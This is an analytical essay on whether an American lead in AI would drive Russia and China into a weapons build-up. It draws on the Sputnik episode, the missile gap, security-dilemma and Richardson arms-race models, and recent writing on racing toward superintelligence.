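# Would an American Lead in AI Push Russia and China into an Arms Race?

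## Sputnik, the reversed analogy and what is in dispute

American companies make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and writers on security disagree about how Russia and China will react if they come to believe that the United States is pulling ahead. Some think an American lead would frighten Moscow and Beijing as the Soviet satellite Sputnik frightened Americans in 1957, and that they would respond as Washington did, with missiles and other weapons. Others expect the two countries to arm whatever the United States does, and think a strong American lead holds them back. Still others say the competition is not an arms race, because most uses of AI have nothing to do with weapons.

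Part of the disagreement is about definitions. An "AI lead" can mean an advantage in the most capable models, in the computing power behind them, or in military use of them, and a country can have one without the others. An arms race means two or more rivals building up weapons unusually fast in response to one another. A country that rearms for its own reasons, or that responds to a rival's advance by building universities and factories, is not in an arms race in this sense. The dispute is over whether Russia and China would respond to an American AI lead mainly by building up weapons.

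Those who think an American lead would push Russia and China into an arms race usually start from the security dilemma. Steps one state takes to be safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind, and all of them can end up worse off. This can happen even if no government wants a war, because they cannot tell what a rival's new strength is for. *Are you really in a race?*, a forum essay on mistaken arms races, traces the idea to the political scientists John Herz (1950) and Robert Jervis (1978).

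### The satellite and the rocket

On the evening of 4 October 1957, the Soviet embassy in Washington was hosting a party for scientists attending a conference on rockets and satellites. A New York Times reporter came back from the telephone with the news that the Soviet Union had put the first artificial satellite into orbit. Roger Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, a history for NASA, describes an unimpressive aluminium sphere, 22 inches across and weighing 183 pounds, with a small radio beacon inside. The first American satellite, then behind schedule, was to weigh 3.5 pounds.

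Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet effort, launched Sputnik on the R-7, a rocket that, according to NASA, began as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). A rocket that could put a satellite that heavy into orbit could also send a warhead to a target thousands of miles away, and the National Park Service, in its account of the arms race, identifies this capability as the real significance of the launch. Moscow had announced a successful test of the missile in August, but the public alarm came with the satellite, which nobody could dismiss as a boast.

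Senior officials were calmer. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, summed up a talk with President Eisenhower by saying that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". Eisenhower then asked about an American reconnaissance satellite. The NASA monograph chapter *One Small Ball in the Air* explains that the administration wanted to fly such satellites over other countries, and Sputnik had just crossed many borders without a diplomatic protest.

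The public did not follow him. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog. On 6 December the Americans invited the press to watch their own attempt, but the Vanguard rocket rose about three feet and disintegrated in flames. Launius told Space.com for its article *Sputnik Moments* that American worries did not fully develop until after that failure. Politics added to them. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on 25 November. Launius judges that Johnson was genuinely concerned but also saw a political opportunity against a Republican president.

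### What the United States did

The best-known measures were civilian. The Army launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA on 29 July, and the agency opened on 1 October, less than a year after Sputnik. It took over an aeronautics agency with 8,000 employees and an annual budget of $100 million, according to the reference article *Outer Space*.

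Congress also funded schools and universities. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 authorised $295 million over four years for low-interest student loans, $70 million a year mainly to equip classrooms for science, mathematics and foreign languages, and 5,500 fellowships. The Capitol Visitor Center records that after Sputnik a Senate committee clerk, Stewart McClure, suggested promoting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances, which explains the Act's name. A programme's title is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it is civilian or military, including in China and Russia today.

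On 7 November 1957 a group of outside experts, the Security Resources Panel (1957), gave Eisenhower's National Security Council a report that became known as the Gaither Report, after the panel's first chairman. The Council had asked mainly about protecting civilians from nuclear attack, but the panel argued for more missiles. It warned that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960, and gave the highest priority to protecting and enlarging the American nuclear striking force. It recommended raising the planned initial force of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and that of shorter-range missiles from 60 to 240, and speeding up Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. It gave somewhat lower priority to fallout shelters for the population.

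Eisenhower did not approve everything on the list. In January 1958 he approved a Council decision calling for further reports through the year, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the panel shows. Holaday's *Presentation to the NSC*, a Pentagon briefing given after that decision, describes a programme of 130 first-generation ICBMs by the middle of 1963 and 120 shorter-range missiles, with more than three Polaris submarine systems still under discussion. That was a substantial force, but far short of 600 ICBMs.

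When Eisenhower did favour more weapons, it was partly for show. He told a later meeting of the National Security Council that the aim was to display additional strength that people could see. He doubted that satellites gave either the Soviet or the American public an impression of military power, and suggested starting work on two more Polaris submarines a year. A government that wants both to reassure its own citizens and to warn a rival has a reason to prefer weapons to laboratories, whatever field the rival has advanced in.

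The State Department's *Sputnik, 1957*, a short official history, says that fear of having fallen behind led policymakers to accelerate both space and weapons programmes. "Accelerate" is the right word because the United States was already developing its Atlas and Titan ICBMs, and the Council had ordered the Gaither study in April 1957, six months before the launch.

### The missile gap

Much of the fear concerned missiles that did not exist. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and American intelligence analysts believed him. In *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history declassified in 2011, Parkinson and Potter compare the forecast that the intelligence agencies adopted in February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis established.

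| | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Forecast of most agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Because the Soviet Union kept testing the R-7, the analysts reasonably but wrongly assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. But the R-7 ran on supercooled fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long, and each site needed enormous support facilities. In about 1958 the Soviet leadership apparently decided to field a handful and wait for a better model. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, the CIA officers in charge of the problem, knew from American contractors that a large missile force would take up to half a million construction workers and many factories, and they could find no sign of either. The Air Force replied that American spy planes had not photographed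 the right places. When the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* appeared in August 1960, the agencies had still not positively identified one operational launch site. Their forecasts for mid-1963 nonetheless ranged from 200 launchers (the Army and Navy) through 400 (the head of the CIA) to 700 (the Air Force). Parkinson and Potter remark that each service's dissent suited its short-term interests.

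Better information ended the argument. The first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union arrived in August 1960. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the Soviet ICBM force was practically non-existent and that Khrushchev wanted to create the impression of a large one. By then John F. Kennedy had won a presidential election in which the missile gap was an issue. On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers in the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), though the Air Force held out for about 50. By the same estimate, the Soviet Union had few of the intercontinental missiles that Americans feared but 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of targets in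 Europe.

The missile gap favoured the United States. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later recalled four Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones. *Are you really in a race?* builds on his memoir to argue that the American "sprint" rested on a mistake and brought large missile forces forward by around five years. Ellsberg's figure of four matches the later count, but he remembered it as coming from the June 1961 intelligence estimate, which still ran to 50 or more. The five-year figure is guesswork, since nobody knows how fast the United States would have built missiles without the scare. A narrower, safe conclusion is that a mistaken belief in a Soviet lead was enough to change American policy.

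The United States kept buying missiles after it stopped believing that the Soviet Union was ahead. A memorandum to the president in the National Security Archive's *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* recommended another 150 Minuteman ICBMs and six more Polaris submarines in the budget year that began in July 1962. The Soviet Union, which was in fact behind, later carried out a large build-up of its own.

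### Turning the analogy round

Today, "Sputnik moment" nearly always refers to American alarm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling the release AI's Sputnik moment. According to the paper, each major Chinese release since, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, has set off the same debate about who is winning.

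In a reverse Sputnik, the United States makes a startling advance that alarms Russia and China. The Chinese reaction to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat the world's best players in 2016 and 2017, is a partial precedent. But a reverse Sputnik would differ from the original in ways that affect whether the events of 1957 are any guide.

Sputnik was launched on a single day, while AI advances through a stream of releases, each a little better than the last. In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a 2025 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Yasir Atalan argues that R1 was no Sputnik partly because the competition is iterative and no single demonstration settles who is ahead. Huw Roberts, in *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* (2025), written for the London defence institute RUSI, suggests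 that a country might discover only slowly that it had fallen behind, as a rival put AI to better use across its economy. A slow discovery gives politicians less to rally around. The contrast with Sputnik is limited, though, because the alarm of 1957 reached its height only after two Soviet satellites and the explosion of an American rocket.

The Soviet state built Sputnik, so Americans were right to treat it as an act of that state. But private firms build the leading American AI models, mostly to sell to businesses and the public. A general in Beijing or Moscow who wants to know how a new model affects the balance of power has to guess what the American government could do with it, and how soon. He may see a commercial product, or assume that the firms will do whatever Washington asks in a crisis.

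The most important difference is the technology. The R-7 rocket that launched Sputnik was built as a weapon, so Americans could readily infer that it could also carry a warhead to Chicago. AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, finds that for this reason scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, although they accept that it could include one in military AI. Critics of the analogy cited in the review add that AI is digital and hard to detect, which makes a false alarm harder to correct. Photographs of launch sites did much to dispel fears of a missile gap, but photographs can't show what an AI model is able to do.

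A reverse Sputnik would also differ from the original in who depends on whom. Atalan points out that Sputnik owed little to American expertise, whereas DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips and drew on published American research. The country alarmed by its rival's lead may now depend on that rival to catch up, and the rival can cut it off. If China then arms, it will be hard to say whether the AI lead or the export controls provoked it.

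Finally, the country that Sputnik alarmed in 1957 was the richer of the two. The Security Resources Panel estimated Soviet output at a little over a third of American output. The United States could afford satellites, student loans and missiles together. China today could also afford such a broad response, but Russia has a much smaller economy and less choice.

It is hard to tell from what Beijing publishes whether anyone there thinks in these terms. *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, dismisses the comparison as a product of "Cold War mentality" and presents Chinese AI as a public good for humanity. It was written about a Chinese success and doesn't mention fear of an American one. That silence is weak evidence that Beijing has no such fear, because a party newspaper would have little reason to advertise it.

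### Four steps that can fail

To get from an American lead to Russian and Chinese weapons, four things have to happen.

An American lead in AI can push Russia and China into an arms race only if they perceive it. As the missile gap showed, rivals can also overlook a real lead or perceive one that does not exist.

An American lead in AI would push Russia and China into an arms race only if they saw it as a military threat. When Sputnik was launched in October 1957, much of the American public saw a threat, but Eisenhower's officials saw a useful legal precedent. A government that regards AI mainly as a source of economic growth might envy an American breakthrough and respond with an industrial plan.

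For an arms race to happen, Russia and China must be able to respond to an American lead. Money, engineers, computing power and time limit what each can do, and these limits differ between the two countries.

And they have to choose weapons over the other things they could do with the same resources.

Someone can think each of these four steps is likely and still doubt that all of them will happen. If each step had an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent.

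Even then, the AI lead would have set off an arms race only if it had caused the buildup and the United States had answered the new weapons with more of its own. Russia and China have other reasons to arm, among them American missile defences and their own territorial ambitions, so their building new weapons would not by itself show that the AI lead was the cause. The order of events can also mislead. The Gaither Report called for 600 missiles five weeks after Sputnik, but the study had begun that spring, before the launch.

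### What a frightened rival can do

Arming is one option among several, and governments have tried most of them.

- **Copy.** The rival builds the same thing. The United States answered Soviet rockets with its own satellites and ICBMs. In AI a copy can be entirely civilian: a Chinese firm trains a model as good as the American one.
- **Offset.** The rival answers a strength with a different weapon that cancels it. American intelligence expected this of Moscow in the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), which found no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers of intercontinental weapons and forecast a large programme of antimissile defences instead.
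- **Steal or sabotage.** Soviet spies took the secrets of the American atomic bomb project. Among the proposals Hatz reviews is one by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by being able to attack the infrastructure it runs on.
- **Attack.** In a preventive attack a state strikes now because it expects its rival to be much stronger later.
- **Negotiate.** In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading that Hatz reports, as an attempt to lock in American nuclear dominance. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to continue talks on AI at a summit in Shenzhen.
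- **Do little.** A government may judge that the lead is harmless or will not last, or that a better answer will be available in a few years.

Attacking and offsetting are military responses by definition. Copying is a military response only when the copy is a weapon or part of one. Governments also combine these options, as the United States did in 1958 when it paid for both physics classrooms and Polaris submarines. A new Chinese plan for AI in industry would therefore not refute the claim. A rise in the Chinese defence budget would confirm it only if evidence tied the rise to the American lead.

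## The view that an American lead frightens rivals into arming

Those who expect a reverse Sputnik base their argument on the security dilemma. Moscow and Beijing might think today's American government harmless and still arm, because a later one could use the AI lead against them and a wrong guess might do them serious harm.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates the dilemma with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid another country's coast and cut off its trade. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, thought Britain had more to fear from a German fleet than Germany had from a British one, because a German fleet could open the way to an invasion of Britain, while a British naval victory would not bring British troops any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this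 position half correct, because the Germans knew that Britain could seize their colonies and merchant ships in any quarrel.

Governments are bad at noticing when they frighten others. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a country planning aggression had any cause to fear it. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, agreed, and quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when no one pursues them. A government that thinks like this will take a rival's objections as proof of bad intentions. An American official who thinks the AI lead is plainly benign could likewise misread a Chinese missile programme as a sign of aggression rather than fear.

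### When it pays to arm

According to Jervis, the security dilemma is driven most strongly by the fear of holding back while the other side does not. A country that could survive being cheated can wait and see. Americans disagreed about whether their country was in that position when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union built the bomb first, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

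A country that is behind in AI may arm even if it believes the leader will probably leave it alone. Suppose it would lose 10 units of security if the leader exploited it while it was unarmed, and 4 if the leader exploited it while it was armed. It would also lose 2 units by arming, whether or not it was exploited. If p is the chance of exploitation, the country can expect to lose 10p if it stays unarmed and 4p + 2 if it arms. It does better to arm when 6p is more than 2, so when p is above one third.

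A growing lead can lower that threshold. If an unarmed country would now lose 20 units instead of 10 when exploited, arming is worthwhile once the chance of exploitation is above one eighth. But the lead might also make weapons less useful. If an armed country would still lose 9 units out of 10, arming saves it at most 1 unit and costs 2, so it is never worthwhile. On these assumptions, a lead can be either too small or too large to push a rival into arming. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows what figures a planner in Beijing or Moscow would use.

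### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argues that the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when preparations for attack and defence look the same. Either condition can hold with or without the other, which gives four possible situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and arms races are likely | Peaceful states still alarm one another, but all of them can be fairly safe |
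| **Preparations look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still pay | "Doubly stable": peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons |

Europe before 1914 comes closest to the doubly dangerous case. Bismarck's wars had been quick, cheap and decisive, and most leaders expected the next one to be the same. Defence budgets were high and rose sharply whenever a rival's did. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, so a mistaken belief about the technology had been enough to drive the arms race. Applying the theory to AI therefore requires asking what Russian and Chinese leaders believe about it, as well as what it can do.

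In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) collect several reasons to believe that AI helps attackers. It might help someone design new biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile missile launchers on which a nuclear deterrent depends. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if the AI were far cleverer than people. They reply that unjustified fears could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

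This view depends mainly on the threat to the deterrent. Jervis treats nuclear deterrence as equivalent to a strong defence. Each side can destroy the other in retaliation, so security is fairly cheap and neither has to match every new weapon the other buys. By his reasoning, Russia and China, which both have nuclear weapons, could stay fairly calm about a growing American AI lead as long as they trusted their second-strike capability, meaning their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

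The case that AI blurs attack and defence is stronger. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) judge the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI to be nearly indistinguishable, and expect armies and businesses to use the same systems widely. Software security is an example. *Before parity*, a spring 2026 essay in China Books Review, discusses Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that one analyst compared it to an atomic bomb. Anthropic let a limited group of institutions use it to repair their systems. China also benefits when companies fix software used worldwide. But anyone who finds a flaw can also break in through it, and nobody in Beijing can tell from the model's abilities whether an American agency intends to repair flaws or exploit them.

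Railways once posed a similar problem. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson, writing for the British army, considered the effects of Britain or Russia building a line to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He thought a British line would give a defensive advantage and a Russian one an offensive advantage. If both countries built lines, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. Jervis points out that Nicholson never considered that neither might build.

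The railway comparison also weakens the argument a little. Governments worried most about railway lines with no commercial value, because only an army could want them. American AI has great commercial value, so a new data centre in Texas is less alarming than a new missile field, though it is not evidence that the United States is peaceful.

### How far each side would push the other

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, worked out a model of what happens once two countries start responding to each other's weapons. PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson*, a blog post from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, explains it in plain words: each country adds arms in response to the other side's arms, which are the threat, and holds back because of its own, which are a burden. In symbols, with x for the leader's arms and y for the follower's:

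dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow. k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other, and a and b measure how much of a burden its own arms are. g and h stand for reasons to arm that don't depend on the rival's current arsenal, such as an old grievance or a territorial ambition.

If k and l are 0.5 and the other four numbers are 1, the arsenals stop growing when x = 0.5y + 1 and y = 0.5x + 1, which happens when both countries have 2 units of arms.

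Suppose the follower counts the leader's AI as 2 extra units of arms. It then reacts to x + 2 instead of x, so its condition becomes y = 0.5x + 2. If the leader did nothing, the follower would go from 2 units to 3. But the leader responds to the new weapons, and the two keep reacting to each other in smaller and smaller steps until they settle at about x = 2.67 and y = 3.33. The leader ends up with a third more arms, although its only advantage at the start was better AI.

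This race stops because the two countries react only moderately. If kl were greater than ab, both arsenals would grow without limit. Close to that point, a small scare has large effects. With k and l at 0.9, the same 2 imagined units raise the arsenals from 10 units each to about 18.5 and 19.5.

Jervis points out that where defence is easier, a country can restore its security by adding less than its rival added, so each response is smaller than the last, whereas responses grow where attack is easier. He also remarks that Richardson's model of arms races fits the years before 1914 well, when leaders believed that attack had the advantage. PRIO cites Ron Smith's finding of some evidence for such models in the military spending of India and Pakistan. Both cases lend the model some support, but they involve hostile neighbours reacting to each other's armies, not to a lead in a civilian technology.

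The model also leaves out most of what governments do. Its two countries do not look ahead, bluff or negotiate. They have only one kind of weapon, so the follower cannot offset the leader's strength with something different, and it cannot respond by building universities. Anyone using the model also has to assume whether a government would count a rival's AI as arms. If the follower counts it as zero, the lead has no effect in the model.

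A bigger arsenal would not by itself confirm the claim. Suppose the follower ignores the AI, but its leaders become more ambitious and h rises from 1 to 2. Its condition is again y = 0.5x + 2, and the arsenals settle at the same 2.67 and 3.33. Distinguishing the two cases would require evidence of what the government feared, or of which weapons it bought and when.

### If the prize is superintelligence

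The argument is strongest when the lead is in superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Americans who call for a race to build it assume that the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what China and Russia would then do.

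AI would give the United States a decisive advantage only if it brought a sudden jump in military power and undermined rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The jump would have to be sudden because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. An American project to build an AI that met both conditions would threaten the survival of China and Russia as independent powers, and they would be rational to treat it that way.

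Russia and China could also find American intentions stated publicly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and imagined an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union fell. That year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

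Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to. It might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely because the work needs huge data centres and a lot of electricity. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time for safety. By this reasoning, a commanding lead is more provocative than a narrow one, since a rival that still has a chance of winning has less reason to do something desperate.

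Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer that nobody raced but will race if it thinks the other is racing. This differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than about 89 per cent likely to be racing. They therefore believe an agreement could survive imperfect inspections.

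The threshold depends heavily on how much mutual restraint is worth to each country. If it is worth 3 instead of 10, racing is the better choice once the chance that the other country is racing passes 50 per cent. If the United States announces that it is racing, that chance is close to 100 per cent and the rival's best response is to race too. In this model, evidence that the United States is racing would provoke the rival, but an American lead alone would not.

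But joining this race counts as arming only because the argument treats superintelligence as a weapon. The theft or attack that the paper also expects would not be an arms build-up. The paper also says that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. If AI improves gradually and spreads, other countries could probably keep their military position without having the best models. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect China to build more missiles because the United States leads in commercial AI by a few months.

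A government that wanted to react only to dangerous projects would have to recognise them. Katzke and Futerman think it could, because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres and would stand out from most civilian work. I trust data centre size less as a sign, since American companies already build very large data centres to train and run the models they sell.

### Racing talk and uncertain power

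Rendall and colleagues worry that governments will misjudge each other's strength well before anyone builds superintelligence. AI is harder to count than missiles, and the tests that measure its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is stronger. One may not know that the other has already broken into its military networks. Each could then enter a crisis expecting to win. A government that cannot measure its rival's lead may also assume the worst and arm against that.

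They add that a government falling behind might let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so that an attack could not prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system. Such automation costs much less than matching the leader's AI, and it would be a particularly dangerous way to arm in response. Several countries have given assurances that people will stay in control, but the paper expresses doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this.

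Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about China than their title suggests. They do not think Beijing is racing to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for dominance comes almost entirely from people connected to the United States. They fear that China may start racing if Washington keeps insisting that a race is under way. In September 2026 Donald Trump proclaimed that whoever wins AI wins.

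If the United States has been ahead and China has still not begun to race, then a lead alone has not been enough to start a race, which counts against the simplest version of the claim. This evidence does not settle the matter, because it concerns China's pursuit of superintelligence and not its missiles or warships, and because a larger lead might have a different effect.

### What comes after winning

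In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks Americans who want to race what they would do after winning. Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. Everyone then knows that it is possible and has some idea how to do it. Xi Jinping declares a national emergency, and China sets out to build its own within a year. The United States could use that year to sabotage the Chinese programme, bomb it, buy China off with a share of the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. Gwern doubts that an American government would carry out the drastic options, and sees little point in winning if it chooses the last.

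The essay's historical parallel is the Manhattan Project, which began as an effort to beat Hitler to the bomb. Germany and Japan turned out to have no serious rival project. Gwern argues that by succeeding, the United States made sure other countries would want the bomb too. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, a short version of Katzke and Futerman's argument, also starts from the atomic bomb. The bomb gave the United States unparalleled influence, but an arms race followed, in which President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war over Cuba at between one in three and even.

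The parallel with the Soviet bomb is imperfect, because Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project before the first bomb exploded. The American success therefore cannot have created Soviet interest, though it may well have made the work more urgent. The imitation that Gwern describes could also be civilian. The essay gives a good reason to expect rivals to copy an American breakthrough, but a weaker reason to expect them to respond by building weapons.

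### Nuclear weapons for those who cannot keep up

Copying is possible only for countries with enough chips, engineers and money. China Books Review says that other countries might turn to nuclear weapons in response to AI capabilities they cannot match, and gives this as a reason for Washington and Beijing to lead a new round of nuclear arms control.

On this view, a weaker country would offset the leader's AI with nuclear missiles, which don't need to match that AI as long as they reach their targets. The earlier calculation can show why an AI lead might discourage a weak country from buying conventional weapons but encourage it to buy nuclear ones. Suppose the leader's AI makes conventional forces so ineffective that a country armed with them would still lose 8 of the 10 units at stake. At a cost of 2, they are never worth buying. If nuclear weapons would cut the loss to 3 at a cost of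 3, they are worth buying once the chance of exploitation is above three sevenths, or about 43 per cent.

All this assumes that the missiles would still reach their targets. If the leading country's AI could find them or shoot them down, a few more would not help much, though a rival might try to build many more, hide them better or prepare to launch them more quickly.

*Before parity* gives the warning in half a sentence, with no example of a government that has reasoned this way. The warning concerns countries other than the United States and China. Russia fits the description only in part. It is much weaker in AI but already has a large nuclear arsenal, so Moscow would choose between relying on that arsenal more heavily and adding new kinds of weapon to it. *Before parity* expects a different response from China. If Beijing doubted that it could control the most advanced models, it might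 put "good-enough AI" into hardware, from barracks to factories, and try to stop the United States from turning better models into real advantages. It would also be more tempted by sabotage the further behind it felt.

### Would a frightened country bargain instead?

Fear does not always make people fight. A country that feels hopelessly outmatched might freeze, or look for the best terms it can get.

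Jervis uses the game of Chicken to describe when a rival would give way. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the worst outcome for both is that neither swerves, so a driver who is sure that the other will keep going has to swerve. Similarly, Beijing would concede if it believed that resisting an American superintelligence would end in disaster and that Washington would not back down. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, using a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

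Those who expect arming answer that a weak country has little to bargain with. *Before parity* draws on the history of nuclear weapons, comparing China to the Soviet Union, to argue that serious talks about control will have to wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. If Chinese leaders think so too, they will try to catch up before they negotiate. But the essay also notes that, while the United States was ahead in AI, the Biden administration secured a commitment that only humans would control nuclear weapons. This shows that a narrow agreement that protects both sides is possible without parity.

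Evidence for paralysis is harder to find. Rendall and colleagues think governments may do little because they dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but that is disbelief rather than paralysis, and one convincing demonstration could end it abruptly. A country that believed in the threat but thought weapons useless would have reason to stay passive, as the calculation with a loss of 9 out of 10 suggests, though it would have to be very sure that no weapon could help.

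A rival that gives way can also still arm later. In October 1962 Nikita Khrushchev, bargaining from the weaker position, agreed to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba. He assured Kennedy that he and his colleagues were "of sound mind" and knew they could not successfully attack the United States. The large Soviet missile build-up came afterwards.

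## The view that a strong lead restrains rivals who would arm anyway

The Cuban crisis can also support the opposite view, because the weaker side backed down. Americans who want their country to stay well ahead in AI reason similarly about China and Russia. They believe that both governments arm for their own reasons, such as China's claim to Taiwan and Russia's war in Ukraine, and would keep arming even if American AI stopped advancing. They consider a narrow gap more dangerous than a wide one, because a rival that is almost level may gamble on overtaking. A wide lead, they argue, gives the leader time to make AI safe and more to bargain with.

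### Ambitious rivals and frightened ones

Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma supports the first view, but his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* sets out two competing models of how conflicts start. In the deterrence model, conflict starts when an ambitious state thinks its opponent is weak or unwilling to fight. Concessions encourage such a state, as the Munich agreement of 1938 encouraged Hitler, and strength restrains it. The spiral model describes the security dilemma, in which both states mostly want to be safe and threats make conflict more likely, as in Europe before 1914.

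| | Deterrence model | Spiral model |
|---|---|---|
| **Why the rival arms** | It wants things it could take by force | It is afraid of the leader |
| **The leader pulls further ahead** | The rival expects less from arming, so it slows down or bargains | The rival is more afraid and arms faster |
| **The leader slows down** | The rival tries to overtake | The rival can afford to slow down too |
| **Cost of applying the model to the wrong rival** | The leader frightens a government that only wanted safety | The leader rewards an aggressor |

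Russia and China could be arming under either model, so a change in how fast they build would be better evidence than a new missile field. If China built faster when the American lead grew and more slowly when it shrank, that would favor the spiral model.

Deterrence also affects the use of weapons more directly than their purchase. The Soviet Union never attacked NATO, but it kept building missiles for decades. An American lead in AI could likewise keep China from invading Taiwan and still push it to arm, in which case both views would be partly right.

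The two sides disagree about whether a growing lead reduces a rival's chance of success faster than it increases the value of catching up. Suppose catching up is worth V to the rival, which must spend C on the attempt and succeeds with probability p. The attempt is worthwhile when pV is greater than C. To use invented numbers, if V is 10 and C is 3, the rival will try as long as its chance is above 30 per cent. A wider lead that cuts the chance from 50 to 10 per cent makes it give up, as the deterrence model predicts. But a wider lead may also make it worse to stay behind. If V rises to 40, a 10 per cent chance is worth 4, which is still more than C, so the rival keeps trying.

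### Two years or two months

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares the effect of superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, and lost 292 people and 31 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

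The size of the lead matters to him mainly for safety. Developers might need to stop for six months at a critical point to make sure they can control their systems. A country that starts two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead after such a pause. A country that starts two months ahead would end up four months behind, so its government would probably refuse to stop.

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could solve this problem while the race is close. The arms agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in superintelligence were decisive, a country could win by cheating. He would therefore wait until the United States was clearly going to win, and then offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and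 would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He thinks Chinese leaders would agree because they would know they could not win.

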